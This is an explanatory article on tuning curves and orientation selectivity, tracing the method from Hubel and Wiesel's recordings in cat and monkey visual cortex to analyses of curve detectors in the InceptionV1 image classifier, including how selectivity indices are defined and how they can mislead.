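# Tuning curves and orientation selectivity in descriptions of vision-model neurons

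## What a tuning curve is, and how it came to be used on a vision network

A tuning curve plots how strongly a neuron responds as one property of a stimulus changes. In vision research, that property is often orientation, the angle of a line or edge. Neuroscientists have long used tuning curves to describe cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cerebral cortex to receive signals from the eyes. In 2020 and 2021, researchers at OpenAI used them to describe parts of an artificial neural network that classifies photographs.

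The classic case comes from *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959); "striate cortex" is another name for V1. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, then at Johns Hopkins University, recorded the electrical spikes of a single cell in an anaesthetised cat while they shone a narrow slit of light onto its retina. The slit measured 1 by 8 degrees of visual angle (1 degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length). The cell did not respond when the slit was horizontal. As they turned the slit towards the vertical, the cell began to fire, and its firing rose rapidly to a maximum. Their figure stacks the recorded traces, one for each angle of the slit.

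To turn the stack of traces into a tuning curve, one counts the spikes at each angle, divides by the duration, and plots the rate against the angle. UCLA's *RF Tutorial* (2016), a laboratory exercise for students, defines an orientation tuning curve as this plot of a neuron's spiking rate against the orientation of the stimulus. A typical V1 cell's curve has a single hump. The example in LibreTexts' *Oriented Edge Detectors in Primary Visual Cortex*, an online textbook chapter, peaks at the vertical and falls off gradually on either side. The angle at the peak is the cell's preferred orientation. The tuning width is how far one can turn the bar from that angle before the response halves, and various indices of selectivity summarize the hump's shape in one number.

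A bar has a position, length, width and contrast as well as an angle. Let r(θ, s) be the average response to a bar at angle θ whose other properties are together s. The experimenter can either fix those properties at some value s₀ and plot T(θ) = r(θ, s₀), or vary them and plot the average of r(θ, s) over every s tried. The two procedures can give quite different curves for the same cell because of how V1 cells are organised.

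### Receptive fields, simple cells and complex cells

Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, define a cell's receptive field as the region of the retina or visual field where light can influence the cell's firing. They mapped receptive fields with small spots of light. They called an area excitatory if a spot there made the cell fire more, and inhibitory if the spot suppressed firing or the cell fired only when the light went off.

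The map explains the tuning of the cat cell above. The excitatory area was a narrow upright strip with an inhibitory area on each side. A vertical slit filled the strip and missed the inhibitory areas. A horizontal slit covered a small piece of the strip and much more of the inhibitory areas, so the two effects cancelled. The cell also did not respond to a disc of light 8 degrees across, which covered the whole field.

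Cells earlier in the visual pathway respond about equally to every orientation. In the retina, and in the relay station between the retina and the cortex, receptive fields are concentric, with a round centre that either excites or inhibits the cell and a surround that does the opposite. When Hubel and Wiesel moved a slit across such a field, the response was roughly the same at every angle, so the cell's orientation tuning curve would be flat. They first tested cortical cells with round spots, which suit concentric fields. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, recounts how the cortical cells stayed silent until one day in 1958, when, several hours into a recording, the two men slid a glass slide with a black dot into their instrument and the cell "went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to a faint straight shadow cast on the retina by the edge of the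 slide, at an angle that happened to suit the cell, and not to the dot.

By 1962 Hubel and Wiesel had classified 303 cortical cells from forty cats, 233 of them as simple. A simple cell has separate excitatory and inhibitory areas that lie side by side with straight boundaries between them, and one can use a map of those areas to predict, at least roughly, how the cell will respond to a stimulus of any shape. For simple cells with a narrow central strip, turning the stimulus 5 to 10 degrees away from the best angle was usually enough to greatly reduce or abolish the response.

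The other 70 cells were complex. They were just as selective for orientation, but Hubel and Wiesel could not predict their responses from maps made with small spots. One cell responded to a thin horizontal slit more or less anywhere in a field 3 degrees across, but tilting the slit by even a few degrees markedly reduced the response. Another responded to a vertical edge anywhere along a stretch of about 16 degrees. Hubel and Wiesel said they could not explain such cells by any simple arrangement of excitatory and inhibitory areas.

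A simple cell and a complex cell can have the same orientation tuning curve and still respond very differently when the bar moves sideways, so it matters whether the experimenter fixes the bar's position or averages over positions. Averaging should leave the shape of a complex cell's curve mostly unchanged. It would lower the peak of a simple cell's curve, because at most positions the bar misses the narrow excitatory strip or lands on an inhibitory flank.

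The pair then turned to monkeys, whose eyesight is much closer to that of humans. Hubel and Wiesel (1968), in *Receptive fields and functional architecture of monkey striate cortex*, recorded from 272 cells in macaques, of which 177 were complex and only 25 definitely simple. Complex cells responded less as a line was turned away from their best angle, and usually stopped responding long before the line was at right angles to it. The decline was generally steeper than in cats, and the pair could determine the preferred orientation of most cells to within 5 to 10 degrees, compared with 10 to 15 in cats. Cells with the same preferred orientation were grouped in columns running down through the cortex, and the columns together covered a range of angles in an orderly way.

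The monkey results also show that describing a cell by one property can mislead, because sharp tuning to one property doesn't predict tuning to another. Some units in the middle layer of the cortex had no preferred orientation. Nearly all the complex cells were sharply tuned to orientation, but only twelve clearly preferred particular colours, which surprised the researchers.

### InceptionV1 and its units

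InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. Given a photograph, it produces a score for each of 1,000 categories, about a hundred of which are kinds of dog. The categories come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Training adjusted the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, to make its scores match the labels, and nobody programmed it to look for lines or curves.

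The network is a stack of layers, most of them convolutional. A unit in a convolutional layer computes a weighted sum of the values in a small patch of the layer below, and it applies the same weights at every position in the image. If a_j(p) is the value of unit j of the lower layer at position p, then unit k of the next layer computes

z_k(p) = b_k + Σ_j Σ_d w_kj(d) · a_j(p + d)

a_k(p) = max(0, z_k(p))

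Here d runs over the positions in the patch, the w are weights, b is a constant, and z is the unit's pre-activation. The second line is the rectifier, or ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Its result, a, is the activation that the next layer receives. Researchers often call a unit a neuron, although it is a bank of identical detectors, one for each location of the patch. Drawing its tuning curve therefore requires choosing a single number per image, such as the activation at the centre.

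The distinction between pre-activation and activation matters for tuning because two images can both leave a unit's activation at zero, one because it contains nothing the unit responds to and the other because it strongly inhibits the unit. Only the pre-activation z, which can be read directly from the network, distinguishes them. Hubel and Wiesel had a similar difficulty in 1959 because a cell cannot fire fewer than zero spikes. Many of their cells had resting rates too low to show suppression, so they first had to raise the rate by lighting an excitatory area.

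Most of the work on tuning in InceptionV1 concerns its first five layers, which between them have 1,056 of the network's roughly 10,000 units.

| Layer | Units | Examples of what its units respond to |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Edges at a given angle and position; contrasts of colour |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Edges at a given angle, with less regard to exact position |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines, tiny curves, corners, textures |
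| mixed3a | 256 | Curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour |
| mixed3b | 480 | Larger curves, spirals, object boundaries, parted fur |

Edge units in conv2d0 resemble simple cells, and those in conv2d1 resemble complex cells. A conv2d0 edge unit is a Gabor filter, a small patch of light and dark stripes that responds to an edge only at certain offsets. A conv2d1 edge unit adds up several of these filters at similar angles, including pairs with light and dark swapped, so it responds whichever side of the edge is brighter, and even if the edge shifts somewhat.

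Feature visualization and dataset examples are two ways to find out what a unit responds to. Feature visualization adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to make the unit's activation as large as possible, and a person then looks at the resulting image. Dataset examples are existing images, here from ImageNet, that the researcher selects by how strongly they activate the unit.

### How the description reached the network

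*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, March 2020), an essay in the online journal *Distill*, borrows explicitly from neuroscience. It opened a series called Circuits, which proposed to study InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and connection by connection, roughly as a biologist studies an organism. The proposal needed some defending because many researchers doubted that individual units represented anything a person would recognise, and some held that image classifiers mostly detect texture and local patterns.

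The essay's first example is the curve detectors of mixed3b, units that respond to curved lines and boundaries. Each prefers a curve at a particular orientation. The authors chose them as a middle case: hardly anyone disputes that networks contain edge detectors, and many people dispute that they contain detectors for ears or faces. To show that curve detectors really do detect curves, Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments:

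1. Feature visualization: an image optimised to make one of these units fire reliably comes out full of curves.
2. Dataset examples: the ImageNet pictures that excite a unit most contain curves at the expected orientation, and those that excite it moderately contain poorer curves or curves at a slightly wrong angle.
3. Synthetic examples: the units respond to computer-drawn curves near the expected orientation, and do not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
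4. Joint tuning: when the authors rotate a picture that excites one unit, that unit gradually stops firing and the unit for the next orientation starts.
5. Feature implementation: the weights leading into a curve detector can be read as a procedure for detecting curves.
6. Feature use: the later units that draw on curve detectors respond to things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
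7. Handwritten circuits: weights that a person sets by hand, following this understanding, largely reproduce the behaviour of the original units.

According to the essay, "dataset examples, synthetic examples, and tuning curves" are classic methods of visual neuroscience. None of the arguments it lists is called a tuning curve, but the term clearly refers to the fourth, which is a modified version of the cat experiment. The original experimenters rotated an artificial slit in front of one cell, whereas the new version involves rotating a photograph and following several units at once, so part of the evidence is how the response passes from one unit to the next. The last three arguments have no real counterpart in the cat and monkey papers, because Hubel and Wiesel could not look up the connections between their cells and had to infer them from the receptive fields and the cells' locations.

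Olah and colleagues claim that the seven arguments together seem to meet "the evidentiary standards we understand to be used in neuroscience". They hedge the claim, were not writing as neuroscientists, and give each argument only a few lines, leaving the detail to later articles. They conclude that curves make these units fire and that each unit has its own preferred angle. They do not claim to have excluded every other cause of firing, only that any other effective stimulus must be rare or produce weaker activations.

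Judging by the acknowledgements, tuning curves seem to have come into the project late, at the urging of someone outside it. The authors thank the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for "pushing us in 2019 on not using tuning curves" and on the importance of families of neurons, which are sets of units that detect variants of the same thing. Wandell was almost certainly objecting that they had not used tuning curves, rather than advising against them, because they list tuning curves among their methods and credit his advice with making the work much stronger. The joint tuning argument reflects both parts of that advice, since it is based on how a whole family of neurons responds to rotation.

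Tuning curves are in some ways easier to work with in a network than in an animal. Hubel and Wiesel spent between 2 and 9 hours on each of the forty-five cells they studied thoroughly for the 1959 paper, and cortical cells vary somewhat in their response to the same stimulus, so a curve has to average over repetitions. InceptionV1 produces the same activations every time it processes the same image, and it produces them for every unit at once. *Neural Encoding II* (2000), a draft chapter of the textbook *Theoretical Neuroscience*, points out that a tuning curve treats a neuron's firing rate as depending on the stimulus at that instant, whereas a real neuron's activity typically depends on the stimulus over some preceding period. This complication doesn't arise in a network that processes one still image at a time, because earlier images don't affect its response.

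Choosing which stimuli to test is still a problem. One of the complex cells that Hubel and Wiesel described in 1962 barely responded to anything they projected onto the screen. It fired vigorously when they held a black object, such as a strip of black tape, against the brightly lit screen, but only if the strip was horizontal, and tipping it by more than 10 degrees silenced the cell. If they had measured this cell only with slits of light, they would have drawn a nearly flat curve and concluded that it had no preferred orientation. A unit with a good tuning curve for lines or curves may also respond to something else that nobody thought to show it, and InceptionV1 does contain units that respond to several unrelated things.

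A tuning curve records how a unit's response changes as one property of a stimulus varies, using one kind of stimulus chosen in advance. For a cell in an animal's brain, this was often the best description available. Researchers can inspect the units of InceptionV1 far more thoroughly, including their weights, and it is less obvious how fully a tuning curve describes them.

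## How orientation selectivity is defined and measured

Hundreds of tuning curves are too many to compare by eye, so physiologists usually reduce each curve to a few numbers, most often the preferred orientation, the tuning width and a selectivity index. Each of these has more than one definition, and the choice of definition can change which of two cells looks more selective.

### Preferred orientation and tuning width

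The simplest estimate of the preferred orientation is the tested angle that gave the largest response. If angles are tested every 20 degrees, the true peak may lie between two of them, and noise can make a quite different angle look best. The alternative is to fit a smooth function to all the responses and take the angle at its peak. Swindale (1998), in *Orientation tuning curves*, tried several functions on recordings from cat V1. The best was a von Mises function, roughly a bell curve for angles, that allowed for some asymmetry. An ordinary bell curve wrapped around the circle fitted nearly as well.

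Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, use the bell curve:

R(θ) = C + R_p · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the angular distance between θ and the preferred orientation, C is the part of the response that doesn't depend on orientation, R_p is the height of the peak above C, and σ sets the width. The tuning width, defined as the half-width at half the peak's height above C, is about 1.18σ.

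Minimising the error of a fit to noisy data can produce an implausibly narrow peak that passes exactly through two points, so Mazurek and colleagues constrain the parameters to plausible values. They also report a width or preferred orientation only if a statistical test shows that the cell is tuned. *Bayesian estimation of orientation and direction tuning captures parameter uncertainty* (2025) offers a way to keep weakly tuned cells by computing a probability for every possible value of each parameter. For a poorly tuned simulated cell, the probability of the preferred angle was spread over a wide range, which is more informative than a single misleading number.

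### Two kinds of index

A selectivity index is supposed to measure how much orientation matters to the cell overall. The traditional ones compare the response at the preferred orientation, R_pref, with the response at right angles to it, R_orth:

OI = (R_pref − R_orth) / R_pref

OSI = (R_pref − R_orth) / (R_pref + R_orth)

The orientation index (OI) and the orientation selectivity index (OSI) both compare a cell's response at its preferred orientation with its response at right angles to it. Both are 0 if the two responses are equal and 1 if the cell does not respond at right angles. Between these extremes, their values differ. A cell that responds half as strongly at right angles has an OI of 0.5 and an OSI of 0.33. Both indices are in common use, so anyone comparing papers has to check which one each paper uses.

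Noise strongly affects these indices because they use only two points on the curve. Mazurek and colleagues simulated a cell with no orientation tuning, averaged ten noisy trials at each angle, and got an OI of 0.58. The preferred angle is whichever one produced the highest average response, so noise alone tends to create an apparent preference.

Circular variance uses every point. Draw each response as an arrow whose length is the size of the response and whose direction is the angle of the stimulus, then add the arrows end to end. If the cell responds equally to everything, the arrows cancel. If it responds mostly near one angle, they add up to a long arrow. In symbols,

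V = 1 − |Σ_k r(θ_k) · e^(inθ_k)| / Σ_k r(θ_k)

where r(θ_k) is the response at the k-th angle, the angles are evenly spaced over the full circle, and n is a whole number that depends on the stimulus. V is 0 for a cell that responds at a single angle and 1 for a cell with a flat curve, so a low variance means high selectivity. Many papers report 1 − V instead, so that higher means more selective.

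Mazurek and colleagues found in simulations that cells with no true selectivity had OIs as high as about 0.5, while 1 − V stayed close to 0 for the same cells. They recommend circular variance for the degree of selectivity and curve fitting for the width and preferred angle. In a commentary on their paper, *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, Tzvetanov (2016) welcomed the criticism of the OI but counted 1 − V among the same discredited quantities. He argued that physiologists should report a cell's tuning characteristics first.

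Dividing the summed arrow's angle by n also gives an estimate of the preferred orientation. Swindale showed that this is equivalent to fitting a cosine to the data, and a cosine described almost none of his cat cells well. He therefore expected a function that matched the curve's shape better to find the preferred orientation more accurately. His simulations confirmed this, except for broad curves sampled every 45 degrees, where all the methods did about equally well.

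### The period of the angle

The factor n accounts for how far a stimulus must rotate before it looks the same again. A line looks the same after 180 degrees, so a cell that responds to a line at 10 degrees responds equally at 190 degrees. The arrows representing these two responses point in opposite directions and cancel. Doubling every angle (n = 2) makes them point the same way. A curved line that bulges upwards bulges downwards after half a turn and looks the same only after 360 degrees, so n = 1. In general, n is 360 divided by the period in degrees.

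All these cases occur in InceptionV1. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes curve detectors as rotated copies of one another around the full circle, whereas line and edge detectors wrap around at 180 degrees. Some units that detect hatched textures, which have lines crossing at right angles, wrap around at 90 degrees and so need n = 4.

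The period can depend on the unit as well as the stimulus. An edge with a bright side and a dark side takes a full turn to repeat, but a unit that ignores which side is brighter gives the same response after half a turn. The period also matters for moving stimuli, because many V1 cells respond more strongly to a bar moving in one direction than to the same bar moving in the opposite direction. The calculation measures orientation selectivity with n = 2, which combines the two directions, and direction selectivity with n = 1.

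### How selective V1 cells are

Ringach, Shapley and Hawken (2002), in *Orientation Selectivity in Macaque V1*, calculated the circular variance and a tuning width for 308 neurons. They showed each cell a drifting pattern of stripes at the cell's preferred spacing and speed, and rotated the pattern in steps of 15 or 20 degrees (10 for a few very sharply tuned cells). They measured the half-width where the response had fallen to 70.7% of its peak, so their widths are narrower than half-widths at half-height.

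The circular variances were spread almost evenly from 0 to 1, with a median of 0.61. More than half of the cells were therefore less selective than a cosine-shaped curve that just touches zero at right angles to the preferred orientation, which has a circular variance of 0.5. The population looks more sharply tuned when measured by width, with a median of only 23.5 degrees. A bell curve of that width, with no other response, would have a half-width at half-height of about 33 degrees and a circular variance of about 0.38.

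The difference comes largely from responses far from the peak. Many cells had a fairly narrow peak on top of a plateau of responses at every orientation. Ringach and colleagues show pairs of cells with nearly the same width but very different circular variances, because one cell in each pair stopped firing at right angles to its preferred orientation and the other did not. They also show pairs with similar circular variances and different widths. In every layer of V1, at least a quarter of the cells had a circular variance above 0.65, and such cells usually respond to some extent at all orientations. This conflicted with the older view that cells without orientation tuning were mostly confined to one layer and to certain patches of another.

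Some of the plateau could be spontaneous firing, which Ringach and colleagues chose not to subtract. Mazurek and colleagues subtract the response to a blank screen, which would make a cell with a high resting rate look more selective. But spontaneous firing can't explain most of the spread in selectivity, because many of the poorly selective cells had resting rates near zero.

The sample also left out cells that responded weakly. Ringach and colleagues required at least 5 spikes per second above a threshold based on the resting rate. *Comparison of orientation encoding across layers within single columns of primate V1*, which reports recordings from 661 macaque neurons, required a response of at least 3 spikes per second to the best stimulus. Distributions like these describe only cells that responded well to stripes, so a fair comparison with a network would need a similar rule for including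 units.

### A worked example

An invented unit shows how much these numbers can hide. Suppose its response to a curve at angle θ is

r(θ) = exp(k(cos(θ − θ_pref) − 1)), with k = 4

This is a von Mises function with a peak of 1 and a period of 360 degrees. Its response falls to half at about 34 degrees from the peak, and with n = 1 its circular variance is about 0.14, which indicates high selectivity. The table compares it with two variants, one with 0.2 added to the response at every angle and one with a second, equal peak 180 degrees from the first.

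| Illustrative curve | Half-width of each peak | V with n = 1 | V with n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peak | 34° | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| One peak plus a constant 0.2 | 34° (measured above the constant) | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Two equal peaks, 180° apart | 34° | 1.00 | 0.43 |

Adding the constant quadruples the circular variance without changing the shape of the peak. The half-width stays at 34 degrees only because it is measured from the constant. If it is measured from zero, half of the new peak of 1.2 is 0.6, and the half-width becomes about 40 degrees. To interpret a width reported in a paper, readers need to know the baseline from which it was measured.

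The two-peaked unit is a worse problem because, with n = 1, it gets the same score as a unit with no tuning, even though it responds strongly at two angles and hardly at all halfway between them. This could happen in InceptionV1, which contains double curve detectors that respond to curves at two orientations. Doubling the angles lowers the unit's circular variance to 0.43, but the one-peaked unit then also scores 0.43, so that index doesn't distinguish the two units. No single choice of n would show that one of them has an extra peak.

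A circular variance of 0.56 could come from a sharp peak on a plateau or from one broad hump with no plateau. These are quite different response patterns, and the difference is obvious in the plotted curves. An index is useful for summarising a population or testing whether two populations differ, but the curve is much better for describing what a particular unit does.

### Sensitivity and invariance

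Even a complete orientation tuning curve doesn't show how weak a stimulus the unit can respond to. Multiplying every response by ten leaves the width, the OI and the circular variance unchanged. Hawken and Parker, in *Contrast sensitivity and orientation selectivity in lamina IV of the striate cortex*, therefore measured contrast sensitivity and orientation selectivity separately in macaques. They measured each cell's contrast sensitivity using stripes at its best orientation. The term "sensitivity" can be confusing here, because Mazurek and colleagues also describe tuning width as the "sensitivity" of the response to the preferred angle.

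The less a unit's response changes when a property of the stimulus changes, the more invariant the unit is to that property. A unit can be selective for one property and invariant to another, and curve detectors are supposed to be both. According to the Circuits article *Curve Detectors*, they tolerate a wide range of radii and are largely invariant to colour, brightness and texture. An orientation tuning curve measured only with black curves of one radius can't test these claims, because a unit that responded only to such curves could produce the same plot.

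### Comparing the network's curves with physiology

The Circuits articles use tuning curves but mostly omit the selectivity indices. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article in the series, also uses tuning curves. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) follows the earlier work on curve detectors by plotting responses to synthetic curves, with activations in standard deviations. None of these articles appears to report a circular variance or an OSI, so there is no published figure to compare with the V1 median of 0.61. Such indices can be calculated for artificial units. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* applies the formula used by Ringach and colleagues to a network model, and *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima, Beyeler and colleagues, 2026) reports an orientation selectivity index for models of mouse V1.

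Dividing all of a unit's activations by the unit's standard deviation puts strong and weak units on a common scale and leaves the circular variance and the width unchanged. Subtracting the unit's average first would change the circular variance, as adding a constant did in the example.

Differences in period can cause a larger error. Circular variance measures width as a share of the period, so a line detector whose tuning curve had the same shape but repeated every 180 degrees instead of 360 would also score 0.14, with a half-width of about 17 degrees instead of 34. A curve detector and a V1 cell with equal circular variances can therefore differ by a factor of two in how precisely they respond to angle. The stimuli also differ, since the macaque experiments used stripes and the curve detector experiments used curves.

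The comparison should also use activations, because circular variance assumes that responses are never negative. If a unit's pre-activation follows the cosine of the angle, its values sum to zero around the circle, and the formula would divide by zero. After the rectifier removes the negative half, the circular variance is about 0.21. If training had also added a constant of 1 to the pre-activation, the rectifier would change nothing and the circular variance would be 0.5. Both units have the same curve-detecting weights, so the difference in selectivity comes entirely from the constant.

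## How curve detectors respond to rotation, radius and shape

Ten curve detectors in layer mixed3b are probably the best-studied units in InceptionV1. Nick Cammarata and colleagues on the Circuits project measured their responses and published the results in 2020 as *Curve Detectors*. They began with photographs to see how the units respond to realistic images, then used computer-drawn curves so they could set the angle and radius exactly.

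### Rotating photographs

The first experiment details the joint tuning argument in *Zoom In*. Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs that strongly excite one of the detectors and recorded the responses of all ten detectors at each angle. They call the result a joint tuning curve because it plots the ten responses on the same axes. Each detector's response forms a roughly Gaussian bump around its preferred orientation. Together the bumps span the circle, though they cover some ranges less than others.

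The rotation experiment helps rule out some mistaken descriptions of a unit. For example, someone who looked only at the photographs that most excite 3b:379 might call it a clock detector, because many of them show clocks. Rotating a clock by 60 degrees doesn't change what it is, so there is no obvious reason why a clock detector would stop firing at that angle while a neighbouring unit started.

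Part of the result comes from how the researchers chose the pictures. They picked photographs that excite a particular detector, so that detector was bound to respond strongly at the starting angle. Even a unit with no orientation tuning would tend to respond less after any change to a picture chosen this way. The gradual decline and the orderly responses of the other nine units are better evidence of tuning, because the selection doesn't guarantee them.

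Rotating a photograph turns everything in it, including the shading, the texture and any lines in the background, so the joint tuning curve can't separate the effect of the curve's angle from the effects of these other changes. It is also hard to change only the radius of a bowl's rim in a photograph, which is why the researchers moved on to drawings.

### Responses below zero

Unit 3b:379 fires in only about 11% of cases across ImageNet, and its average pre-activation is about −200. A plot of activations therefore omits most of what happens in the unit. Cammarata and colleagues also looked at the pre-activations, sampling images at random from different parts of the range.

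| Pre-activation of 3b:379 | What the pictures typically contain |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves similar to the unit's feature visualization |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, for example too flat or slightly off-angle |
| Near zero | Straight lines, no arcs at all, or in some cases curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

As a curve turns away from the unit's preferred orientation, the pre-activation falls, reaches zero at very roughly 45 degrees and then becomes strongly negative. A straight line and an opposing curve can both leave the activation at zero, but the line typically brings the pre-activation close to the firing threshold, well above its average of −200, while the opposing curve strongly inhibits the unit.

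Later layers receive only the activation, so this difference does not affect them. It matters for explaining the unit because it shows that, under the unit's weights, some curves count as evidence against the preferred curve. The tuning width also depends on where the pre-activation crosses zero. If the pre-activation follows the cosine of the angle from the peak, minus a constant, and crosses zero at 45 degrees, the response after the rectifier falls to half its maximum at about 31 degrees. Changing the constant to move the crossing to 60 degrees increases this half-width to about 41 degrees, without changing the weights.

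Physiologists can see some of the corresponding range in a cortical cell if the cell fires at rest, because its rate can then fall. Hubel and Wiesel often had to raise the resting rate artificially, but many cells do not need this. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) recorded from 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, a later visual area, while macaques looked at natural images. They then trained a network to imitate each neuron and used these imitations to predict responses to 1.2 million images. Many of the neurons had a raised baseline firing rate, which one visual feature increased and a different feature suppressed. Their activity varied roughly linearly between the two extremes.

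In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) used models of neurons in macaque V4 to choose images that should suppress those neurons, then showed the monkeys those images. The neurons fired less than they did for a plain grey screen, so something in the images actively inhibited them. Plots of firing rate can therefore show inhibition by opposing stimuli in some cells. A cell that is nearly silent at rest still has the same problem as a rectified unit, because its firing rate can barely fall any further.

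### Curves of every angle and radius

For the next experiments, Cammarata and colleagues wrote a program that draws a curve with a chosen orientation and curvature, the two properties that seemed, from the photographs, to affect the units' responses most. Curvature is 1 divided by the radius, so a tight curve has a high curvature and a straight line has a curvature of zero. The design follows earlier experiments on curve-selective neurons in the brain. The researchers plotted each unit's responses as a heatmap, with orientation on one axis, radius on the other, and colour showing their strength.

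The strongest responses were up to 24 standard deviations above the unit's average over the dataset. They came from curves with a similar orientation and curvature to the unit's feature visualization, so two different methods give similar results for what excites the unit most.

When 3b:379 fires, the strengths of its activations follow an exponential distribution, which has a much longer tail than a bell curve. A response of 24 standard deviations would be practically impossible under a bell curve, but here it should occur about once in 570,000 image positions, assuming the unit fires 11% of the time and the standard deviation comes from the activations after the rectifier. A dataset of over a million photographs could well contain some examples, so the drawings, though extremely effective stimuli, may still resemble things that appear in photographs.

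The region of strong responses in the heatmap is roughly triangular. Where the radius is large and the curves are almost straight, the unit responds only to a narrow range of orientations. The range widens as the curves get tighter. Cammarata and colleagues explain that a tighter curve contains more curve orientations, from none in a straight line to all of them in a full circle.

Some simple geometry makes the explanation more precise. An arc of length L and radius R turns through L/R radians from one end to the other. If the middle of the arc points in direction θ, the directions along it run from θ − L/2R to θ + L/2R. Suppose the unit responds whenever any part of the arc points within a tolerance w of its preferred direction φ. Then it responds when

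|θ − φ| ≤ w + L/2R

The range of effective orientations is narrowest for a straight line, where L/2R is zero, and spreads out on both sides as R shrinks.

In an invented example, the arc is 80 pixels long and the tolerance is 20 degrees. At a radius of 60 pixels, the arc turns through about 76 degrees, and the unit responds up to 58 degrees either side of its preferred orientation. At a radius of 240 pixels, the arc turns through 19 degrees, and the unit responds up to about 30 degrees either side. The model is crude, since it ignores inhibition from the parts of the curve that point the wrong way and predicts only whether the unit responds. But it explains how a unit with fixed weights can have a tuning curve twice as wide for one radius as for another.

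### A tuning curve as a slice

Those two radii correspond to two parallel slices through the heatmap. Each slice is an orientation tuning curve whose width applies only at that radius. A report that a curve detector has a half-width of 35 degrees is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the radius.

At the extremes, the choice of slice can change the tuning curve's shape and period as well as its width. Rotating a full circle about its centre doesn't change the image, so the orientation tuning curve for circles must be flat, however selective the unit is for arcs. The period is 360 degrees for ordinary curves but 180 for a thin straight line, so the period used in a selectivity index also depends on the radius.

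Tuning in V1 depends on the slice in a similar way. *Geometry and dimensionality reduction of feature spaces in primary visual cortex* (2015) uses a mathematical model of V1 receptive fields to show that orientation tuning width depends on spatial frequency (how closely the stimulus's stripes are packed). It also compares the model with measurements from cats. For an idealised Gabor filter, the orientation tuning curve is close to a von Mises function whose sharpness, k, is proportional to spatial frequency. If the half-width is 34 degrees at one frequency, doubling the stripe width increases it to about 49 degrees, and halving the stripe width reduces it to about 24.

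Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, treat the response of a neuron in the visual cortex as a landscape over the space of all images, where height is the strength of the response. Each contour line, or level set, is a collection of images that produce the same response. The heatmap for a curve detector is a small two-dimensional piece of such a landscape, and an orientation tuning curve is a path across it.

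A tuning curve looks bell-shaped only if the path of tested images passes near a peak in the neuron's response. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, therefore first found synthetic images that strongly activated each neuron, then measured tuning around those images. The tuning there was smooth and bell-shaped. In later recordings from macaques, Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, found that tuning could look bell-shaped or ramp-like, depending on how close the search had come to the neuron's preferred features. A ramp may be one side of a bell-shaped curve whose peak lies outside the tested images.

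Experimenters sometimes avoid choosing a single radius by taking the maximum response over all the radii they tested. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) does this for curve detectors in vision transformers, a newer type of image network that divides a picture into patches. For each angle, the paper takes the highest activation across all patches and all the curvatures drawn. This gives one tuning curve per detector, but it can make the curve wider. At every angle the maximum is at least as high as the response at any single radius, so the curve can never be narrower than the one measured at the radius that gives the unit's strongest response. It can be considerably wider if the strongest responses at different angles come from different radii.

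Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, set the weights of some artificial curve detectors by hand and found that they approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. Comparing whole heatmaps in this way is a stricter test than matching a tuning curve at one radius, because a hand-built unit with the right tuning width at a radius of 60 pixels could easily have the wrong width at 240. Other researchers have since used the same kind of stimuli on learned combinations of units. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* varies both orientation and radius, and Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, vary orientation.

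### Wisps

The triangles in the heatmaps contain fine streaks, which Cammarata and colleagues call wisps, where a tiny change in orientation or curvature moves the response by several standard deviations. Two curves that a person could barely tell apart can therefore produce very different responses. The researchers conclude that curve detectors are "fragile and non-robust". They report the same problem in many other families of units, as early as the edge detectors of conv2d1, so at least part of the fragility may come from the layers below.

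The wisps make the Gaussian-like bumps of the joint tuning curve harder to interpret. A curve sampled every 10 or 20 degrees would usually miss wisps that are a degree or two wide, and averaging over many photographs would blur them, since they would fall at slightly different angles in each. The bump describes the unit's average behaviour around an angle well, but it is a poor predictor of the response to a particular picture. An estimate of the response at 10 degrees, taken from the smooth curve, could be wrong by several standard deviations.

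Some of the roughness could also come from the drawings, because a curve on a pixel grid changes in small jumps as it rotates. The heatmap alone doesn't distinguish the effect of these jumps from the unit's own fragility. The jumps would affect how one interprets the streaks, but they would not make the unit robust, since photographs consist of pixels too.

The wisps can't yet be fairly compared with the smooth tuning that Wang and Ponce found in the cortex. In their macaque experiments, Ringach and colleagues mostly rotated the stripes in steps of 15 or 20 degrees, which is far too coarse to show anything like a wisp. Because cortical responses are noisy, an experimenter would need many repetitions at very closely spaced angles to find out whether a real neuron's tuning curve has fine structure.

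Cammarata and colleagues also point out that the wisps appeared when they varied only two properties. An image has thousands of pixels that can change independently, so there are probably much smaller changes that would have larger effects. The researchers suggest studying deliberately chosen changes of this kind, called adversarial attacks, on single units in the early layers, where it is feasible to trace the whole computation back to the pixels.

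### From angles to curves

Curve detectors respond to curves with a wide range of radii, and they respond partially to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations. One can think of a straight edge as a curve of infinite radius. But these results could also mean that the units respond to any shape with roughly the right orientation and have no particular preference for curves.

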